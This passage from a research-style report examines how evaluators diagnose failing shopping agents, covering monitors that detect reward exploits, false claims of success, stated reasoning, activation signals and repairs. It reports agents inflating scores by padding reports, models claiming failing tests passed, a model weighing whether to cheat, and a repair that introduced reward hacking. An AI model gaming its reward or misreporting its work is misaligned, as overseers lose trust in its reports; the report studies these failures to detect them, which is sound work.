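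The two-rule program has an unfair advantage because its rules are the same definitions used to label attempts. Its result still shows that an evaluator doesn't need a language model to look for a known exploit. In a shop, a short program can find every purchase made without a requested option, but it can't determine why the agent skipped that option.

With so few episodes, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 39% to 84% for the share of exploits Gemini caught and from 0.5% to 14.5% for its false alarms. Kezendirane also found that in 80% of comparisons (interval 66% to 93%), Gemini rated an exploit as more suspicious than an honest failure with an inflated score. Guessing would give 50%, and the success criterion, set in advance, was 70%.

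More evidence didn't always help. When Kezendirane added a summary of every change to the report and the orders, the 8B monitor's false alarms under the first prompt rose from 10 to 20. Gemini with the effect-based prompt caught 9 exploits instead of 11.

The 8B monitor's false alarms were also mostly unrelated to inflated scores. In a later set of episodes by an even smaller agent, it flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. Nearly all of those failures had scores below the agent's real progress, because the agent had done correct work without marking it complete.

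### How often a flag is right

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms if exploits are rare. Let b be the share of failed episodes that are exploit attempts, c the share of those the monitor catches, and f the share of honest failures it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f).

If 5% of failed episodes are exploit attempts, 1,000 failed episodes contain 50 exploit attempts and 950 honest failures. At the rates in the table, Gemini would flag about 32 of the exploit attempts and 27 of the honest failures, so 54% of its flags would be right. The 8B monitor with the first prompt would flag about 46 of the exploit attempts and 543 of the honest failures, so only 8% of its flags would be right.

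| Share of failures that are exploit attempts | 8B monitor, first prompt | Gemini | Two-rule program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 19% | 26% |
| 5% | 8% | 54% | 65% |
| 20% | 29% | 85% | 90% |

The 54% is uncertain. About 19% of Gemini's flags would be right if its true false-alarm rate were at the top of its interval, and about 87% if it were at the bottom. These calculations leave out successful episodes, where any flag would be a false alarm.

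An evaluator can estimate what share of failures are exploits by applying replay and repair to a random sample of them. The share may well be below 5%, since the later set of episodes contained 4 exploit attempts alongside the 162 honest failures.

Gemini could still save work as a first filter. An evaluator who replayed only the 59 episodes it flagged would find 32 of the 50 exploit attempts. With the 8B monitor, the evaluator would find 46 but would have to replay 589 episodes, more than half the total.

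### An exploit that nobody had described

Kezendirane also tested an exploit that was not mentioned in the rules or any prompt. The agent added orders from outside the task to its report and completed them correctly. If an agent has completed two of four required orders, its score is 2/4, but adding two completed orders from outside the task raises the score to 4/6.

Gemini flagged none of the 25 new scripted episodes of this kind, even with the prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score. Across different prompts and views of the evidence, it mentioned the extra orders in 82 of its 100 explanations, but it usually treated them as irrelevant work by an agent that had failed to finish.

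Given the plain log and the first prompt, the 8B monitor flagged all 25 episodes and none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But in each explanation, it wrote that the agent had removed required orders, when the agent had added extra ones. Given the summary of changes, it also flagged 15 of the honest failures. The monitor seems to have reacted to any change in the list of orders, so it might not catch an exploit that leaves the list alone.

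A shopping monitor could fail in the same way. If its prompt warns about skipped options and unread descriptions, it may describe an unusual search accurately but miss that the agent is targeting words the scoring program accepts. Kezendirane suggests having the monitor recompute the score without the questionable action, but hasn't tested this.

### False claims of success

A language model's accuracy in judging an episode depends heavily on the kind of evidence it sees. On the contest problems in *EvilGenie* that had clear answers, GPT-5 caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one honest solution. The full dataset contained only 12 hacks, and they were easy to spot because hard-coded answers are visible in the agent's program.

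Judges did much worse when they had to decide whether an agent had done what it claimed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent reports a task as complete but the records show otherwise. False success accounted for 47% of failures in the retail part of a customer-service benchmark.

Advani tested five judge models with several prompts. The best combination ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time. The judges relied too much on confident closing messages. Giving them the task's full requirements didn't solve the problem, and removing the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 58% to 64%.

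A classifier that counts words and short phrases reached about 83% accuracy on tasks it hadn't seen. If people could review only 10% of episodes, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms. The classifier also learned the vocabulary of each field, and its accuracy fell to about 67–70% when it moved between airline and retail tasks. A shop would need its own labelled episodes, perhaps 50 to 100 of each kind.

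A false claim of success is weak evidence of reward exploitation. An agent may say it bought the right size only because it misread the size label. In WebShop, a false claim can't raise the reward, which depends only on the purchase. It could raise the reward in a shop where a language model grades the conversation and scores confident claims higher.

### The agent's stated reasons

Many agents write down their reasoning before they act. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents without instructions about the user's values treated star ratings and bestseller badges as reasons to commit. One wrote, "this product looks fine and has ratings".

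The agent's stated reason describes what it noticed on the page but doesn't explain how it came to accept so little evidence. It suggests the agent was easily satisfied and wasn't considering reward, but the agent might have given the same reason if training had rewarded it for buying plausible products quickly.

Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more careful. False successes made up 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's failures, the highest share among the eight model families in Advani's customer-service data. In those episodes, the model tended to argue in its reasoning that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

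The flawed reward may also make the agent's reasoning less useful as evidence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues this using deliberately wrong rewards, such as one given only for answers over the word limit. If that holds for shopping, an evaluator should trust an agent's explanations least when the agent was trained on a reward with known faults.

An agent's stated reasons are more useful alongside experimental results. Cherep and colleagues used a language model to record whether an agent's reasoning mentioned the price, the rating or the nudge, and which of these it gave as the deciding factor. An evaluator can compare those records with the measured effect of each factor. If adding a badge changes a third of the purchases but the agent rarely mentions badges, its stated reasons omit something that influenced its choices.

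An open admission deserves more weight than an innocent explanation. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) quotes GPT-OSS-20B after 23 failed attempts at a programming problem. The model wrote that it couldn't produce a solution and "might cheat", then considered calling a function it wasn't supposed to use. A shopping agent would give similarly direct evidence of reward exploitation if it wrote that buying the wrong size would still earn most of the credit.

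### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had three open models write short stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, none involving cheating. They derived a signal they call "task badness" from the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of story.

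They then measured this signal in Qwen3.6-27B as it worked on programming tasks with contradictory tests, where the only way to pass was to cheat. In runs where the model cheated, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the cheating. It barely changed in the other runs. The rise was larger in a cheating run than in an honest one about 77% of the time.

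But no fixed level worked as an alarm, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the other runs typically cheated. An evaluator would have to track changes within an episode and accept many errors.

The researchers also changed the activations directly. On one task, subtracting some of the signal reduced Qwen's cheating from 97% to 39% of runs. On another, adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. This suggests that the signal contributes to cheating, but the changes were about ten times larger than the signal's natural rise. Subtracting still more stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs this was because the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

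In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was higher in cheating runs than in honest successes, but about as high in honest failures. An evaluator could therefore use it to tell that the task was going badly for that model, but not whether the model would cheat, which is what the evaluator needs to know. Subtracting the signal reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but subtracting one of the two random directions tested reduced it further, to 1 run in 146, so the reduction can't be credited to the signal itself.

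In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose before the model cheated on the contradictory tests, and changing the signal affected how often it cheated. But changing the signal made no significant difference on a business task with instructions that didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's work was allowed.

Nobody appears to have tried this on a shopping agent, and WebShop would be a difficult first test. An agent that buys after three actions has little time to accumulate failures, and it sees no score until the episode is over. The signal is more likely to help with an agent that searches repeatedly, finds nothing suitable and then settles for a near match. The evaluator would also need access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

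For those models, an evaluator can edit the agent's history, a method Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend, to test whether earlier failures influenced the agent. The evaluator restores the last results page and replaces the record of failed searches with neutral text of the same length. If the agent now keeps looking instead of buying the near match, the failed searches had led it to settle.

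## Reaching a verdict and choosing a repair

Each test so far rules out some explanations of a bad purchase but not others, so a verdict has to combine several results. Each verdict should also cover only one stage of shopping, because an agent may search badly for one reason and skip options for another, and a single label for the whole agent would hide the difference.

### The decision table

The table shows what each explanation predicts. A stopping habit here means the agent ends its search after finding a few acceptable products, regardless of how much reward they would earn.

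| Test | Scoring fault | Steering by the shop | Incompetence | Stopping habit | Proxy-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People re-score the purchase | Acceptable after all | Still bad | Still bad | Still bad | Still bad |
| Stage rates from the log | Losses where the program matches words | Promoted products opened and bought | Poor queries, wrong clicks, repeated pages | Few products opened, no later pages | Skips requirements that cost little reward |
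| Agent gets the right page or a shortlist | Chooses well, scores badly | Chooses well | Chooses badly | Chooses well | Chooses well |
| Same products in a plain shop | Little change | Much better | Little change | Better if good products now come early | Little change |
| Near matches stop earning credit, and the agent knows | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change at first | Compares more, selects options |
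| Agent must look further before buying | Little change | Often better | Little change | Better | Better if it finds a full match |
| Reruns from just before the purchase | Same acceptable purchase | Changes with the layout | Fails again, or succeeds by luck | Stops at the same point | Buys early while near matches pay |

The manual re-scoring by Yao and colleagues and the matched control in *CAVEAT* are published shopping experiments. Most of the other predictions follow from the definitions or carry over from other settings. Nobody appears to have run all of the tests on a single agent.

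The re-scoring comes first because a scoring fault distorts every later result that depends on the score. Monitor flags don't have a row because monitors miss some exploits and flag some failures that involve no exploit. A flag is a good reason to rerun an episode, but it isn't enough for a verdict.

Some combinations of results stay undecided:

| Results | Explanations still standing | Next test |
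|---|---|---|
| Chooses well on the right page, and improves when told that only full matches count | Proxy-seeking, or a misunderstanding of the task | Explain what the user needs without mentioning the score |
| Chooses well on the right page, but ignores the new rule | A stopping habit, or a trained routine that a prompt can't shift | Retrain copies under the old and new rules |
| Chooses badly on the right page and ignores the new rule | Incompetence, possibly with proxy-seeking behind it | Teach the skill, then repeat the reward test |
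| Does better in the plain shop, but stops early in both | Steering that works through a stopping habit | Fill the first page with acceptable products that carry no labels |

The third row is easy to overlook. An agent that can't select a size can't show whether it would do so if it could, so a finding of incompetence is not evidence of how the agent will behave once it has the skill.

### Verdicts for agents A and B

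All the results for agents A and B are invented. In the earlier log, A failed most often at the options stage, while B usually failed because its searches never returned a suitable product. We assume that people have since re-scored the purchases and confirmed they were bad.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Option rate in ordinary episodes | 33% | 80% |
| Right options when placed on the right page | 108 of 120 | Not tested |
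| Option rate with neutral text added | 35% | Not tested |
| Option rate when told that only a full match counts | 80% | About 80% |
| Search stage when told that only a full match counts | Not tested | No improvement |

A can select options, since it got them right in 90% of the trials on the right page (95% confidence interval 83% to 94%). But it got them right in only 33% of the ordinary episodes where it had a suitable product open. Stating the new rule closed most of that gap, while neutral text closed almost none of it. Neither incompetence nor a habit that ignores reward can explain results like these.

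The provisional verdict for A is proxy-seeking, but only at the options stage. This assumes that A trained on a reward with partial credit, because otherwise it had no opportunity to learn that a near match earns reward.

A serious objection to this verdict is that skipping options didn't increase A's reward, just as it didn't for the 2022 agent. Even under the old rule, an agent that picks the right option 90% of the time gets more reward by choosing options than by skipping them. At most, partial credit during training was high enough for the habit of skipping them to persist.

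A may also have misunderstood the task. It may have read the size in the instruction as a preference and learned that it was a requirement only when the prompt stated the rule. To test this, the evaluator can add a sentence about the user that doesn't mention scoring, such as "The shopper can't use any other size." Another version of the prompt adds that the score ignores options.

| Text added to the prompt | Option rate if A follows payment | Option rate if A had misunderstood |
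|---|---|---|
| Only a full match counts | 80% | 80% |
| The shopper can't use any other size | About 35% | About 80% |
| The shopper can't use any other size, but the score ignores options | 35% or less | About 80% |

If the results match the last column, the verdict changes to misunderstanding, and a clearer prompt may be the only repair A needs.

One different result in the original tests would also have overturned the verdict. If the neutral text had raised A's option rate to 78% instead of 35%, the rule would have added almost nothing. A would then be taking more care whenever its prompt was longer, and the evaluator would have no evidence that the reward mattered.

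The verdict for B is incompetence at the search stage. B already selected options well, and learning that near matches were worthless didn't help it find better products. The second result is weak evidence on its own, because knowing that rule doesn't teach an agent to write better queries. The evaluator should also run the earlier check on B's queries, because training B would be the wrong repair if the search engine is at fault.

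### Matching the repair to the verdict

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing, and the fix is to change what is rewarded. In the second, the reward may be reasonable but the environment has a loophole, and the fix is to close it. Partial credit for shoes in the wrong size belongs to the first kind. Agents' use of internal shopping tools, contrary to the documentation, is closer to the second, because the shop could have blocked access to them.

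| Verdict | Repair to try | What should improve if the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring fault | Correct the matching rules and rescore | Success rate, with the same purchases |
| Steering by the shop | Re-sort or filter the results before comparing | The gap between the plain and steered shops |
| Incompetence | Train the weak skill or supply a tool for it | The weak stage when tested alone |
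| Stopping habit | Add a check before the purchase | Products compared, then success |
| Proxy-seeking | Change what the reward pays for and retrain | Options selected without a reminder |
| Misunderstanding | Rewrite the prompt | Success, at once and without training |

The predictions in the last column make each repair another test. If A's other stage rates hold, stating the rule should raise its successes from 36 to about 86 in 200 episodes. Writing that number down before the repair prevents the evaluator from explaining away a smaller gain.

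An improvement alone doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because a failed episode may succeed on a second attempt without any repair. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of systems made up of several language-model agents, warns that rerunning a whole task makes it hard to tell whether the repair worked or the second run was lucky. It recommends keeping the history up to the intervention, changing one thing, and checking whether the original fault has gone. For A, that means counting selected options as well as successful purchases.

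### A check before buying

*CAVEAT* includes a repair for agents that stop searching too soon. Li, Epperson and colleagues added two components to the agent's software to make CAVEAT-Harness, which has no access to the right answer. Before browsing, the model writes down the user's requirements and preferences, and this specification stays fixed for the whole episode. Before buying, the agent can call a verification tool that prompts it to explain, using what it has seen, why it has searched enough and why no missing fact could change its choice.

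The researchers also tested a prompt that gave the same advice without either component. These are the optimal purchase rates in the steered shop:

| Model and catalogue | Ordinary software | Advice in the prompt | CAVEAT-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra, about 70 products per task | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, 2,112 products per task | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The advice nearly doubled the number of steps, and the full software slightly more than doubled it, so extra effort can't account for most of the difference. On the large catalogue, the verification tool alone reached 66.7% and the written specification alone 6.7%. That fits a stopping habit, since the component that checks the decision to stop accounted for most of the improvement. But these large-catalogue figures come from five tasks with three attempts each, so 80.0% means 12 purchases out of 15.

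The repair worked without retraining the models or changing the reward for a purchase, so Sol could already find the best product and didn't need a new reward. The repair's success doesn't show how Sol acquired the habit.

The same software barely helped Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. Its success rate on 16 tasks rose from 0% to 4.2%, or 2 successful purchases in 48 attempts. Li, Epperson and colleagues then trained the model on examples from GPT-5.6-Sol, including corrections to its own attempts, but it still reached only 22.9% with the same software. Because the model needed training to follow the procedure, its failures look like incompetence rather than haste.

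### A repair that left the wrong products

*HarnessX* (2026) reports a broader attempt at repair on WebShop itself. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the records of failed episodes and proposed changes to the shopping agent's prompts, tools and control software. A program rejected any change that broke a task the agent had already solved. On 100 instructions, with a task counted as solved if either of two attempts earned full reward, the best results were:

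| Shopping model | Before | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 49% |

At first, many agents repeatedly rewrote their queries or paged back and forth without buying anything. The changes reduced these loops, partly by telling agents to commit earlier. Of the remaining failures, 46% were wrong products, 21% were page loops, 17% were colour mismatches and 17% were unchecked details such as size. A colour-matching tool fixed none of the tasks it was meant to fix.

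So the original failure rate combined at least two faults, and repairing one exposed the other. Advice to commit earlier is the opposite of what a hasty agent needs. It may have caused some of the wrong purchases, since these include cases where the agent settled for a weak match before comparing alternatives.

*HarnessX* also shows that a repair can work without confirming the theory behind it. Each proposed change came with a list of tasks it should fix. On WebShop, changes to the prompt were the most consistently useful, but they fixed only 37% to 50% of the tasks on their lists. On another benchmark, a change raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%, partly by introducing reward hacking. The agent passed some of the newly solved tasks by exploiting patterns in the answer format that the scoring program accepted.

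The WebShop gains would probably be smaller on new instructions, because the researchers measured them on the same 100 instructions that guided the changes and reported the best round. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 49% to 46% by the final round.

### Whether one agent's repair helps another

A team that finds a repair with a strong model may want to use it in a cheaper one. The action-replacement experiment by Liao and Liang, described earlier, bears on this. They used 60 failed WebShop episodes from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and listed alternative actions at up to three points in each episode, including every other button on the page. Different models' runs then chose the replacement for the agent that had failed:

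| Agent carrying out the repair | Model whose runs chose it | Reward lost compared with using the agent's own runs | Share of the benefit of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | 0.07 | 45% |
| Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | 0.08 | 49% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.17 | 53% |

The last column compares the loss with the gain from choosing carefully instead of at random. Using another model's choice was therefore still better than choosing at random, but it lost about half of that gain. More testing with the wrong model did not make up for this loss. Repairs chosen from twenty runs per action by the 14B model were worth 0.091 to the 7B agent, while repairs chosen from two of the agent's own runs were worth 0.106.

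Training can make a model worse at choosing repairs for its earlier version. In the household game ALFWorld, Liao and Liang trained the 7B agent on its own successful repairs, then had the trained version choose repairs for the original. The original's chance of success was 0.55 to 0.60 lower than when it chose its own repairs. The trained version no longer needed help at most of the points where the original did, so it had little basis for choosing between the repairs.

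These experiments replaced single actions and didn't test new prompts or rewards, which might transfer better. Still, an evaluator who repairs A shouldn't assume the same change will help B, or that the verdict on A will hold after its next round of training.

### The cost of a wrong verdict

If the evaluator mistook A for a poor searcher, A would get more search training under the old reward. As calculated earlier, even perfect search would raise its successes only from 36 to 45 in 200 episodes. The number of episodes in which it opened a suitable product but didn't select the right options would rise from 80 to 100. The task score would probably rise too, so the training would look successful.

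The opposite mistake would be to treat B as a proxy-seeker and reward it only for full matches. In 120 of B's 200 episodes, no suitable product appeared. As with any weak agent, full matches on those instructions may be too rare for B to learn from. *ShopSimulator* notes that an all-or-nothing reward generally makes gradual learning hard.

*Shop-R1* (2025), which trains models to predict what human shoppers do next, calls the same problem a "no-reward" plateau. It gives partial credit for the right type of action and for the right details, with more credit for the harder parts. Without this weighting, models could collect easy points by repeatedly predicting that the shopper would leave. For B, a reasonable compromise would be to reward it for reaching a results page that contains a suitable product, and to check that it doesn't then stop there.

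Misdiagnosing steering or mis-scoring also wastes effort. Retraining an agent to resist a biased shop won't help if the shop was neutral, and training on faulty scores teaches the agent to reproduce the scoring errors.

### What an evaluation report should publish

Others can check a verdict only if the report includes enough detail to repeat the tests that matter. The list below combines published recommendations with requirements specific to shopping agents.

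1. The exact agent: model and training version, prompt, sampling settings and step limit. Liao and Liang's results show why the training version belongs here. The report should also state whether the agent trained on the shop's reward or could read the scoring code.
2. The scoring code, the results of the manual re-scoring, and the rule that reviewers used to accept or reject a purchase.
3. The task score and the success rate separately, for the agent, for the version before reward training, and for the program that buys the first result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting proxy and true performance side by side, and suggests comparing the gap between them with the gap in the starting model. The second comparison matters in WebShop because partial credit creates a gap even for a program that has learned nothing.
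4. Counts for every stage, with denominators, and the number of independent runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, cites a comparison in which one model exploited its tests in 0.6% of cases and a relative of it in 13.9%. "Twenty-three times as often" would be accurate, but it would hide how rare the behaviour was in the first model.
5. The full text of every prompt variant, including the neutral ones, and which tests the evaluator planned before seeing any results.
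6. For each claimed cause, whether someone changed that cause and reran the agent or only read the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to a catalogue of agent failures in which missing checks were also frequent in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run proves little.
7. How closely the restored shop matched the original. This comparison should cover the pages as well as the final score. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's replay test, the final scores agreed in all 24 saved states even when the steps in between had diverged.
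8. The effect of the repair on new instructions, beside a control without the repair, and whether the bad behaviour persisted once the loophole was closed.
9. The verdict for each stage, the explanations that remain possible, and a result that would overturn it.

For A, the last entry would list misunderstanding as the remaining rival explanation and give the option rate expected when the prompt explains the shopper's needs without mentioning the score. The evaluator should also release the complete episode logs so that readers who doubt the verdict can recount the skipped options without rerunning the agent.
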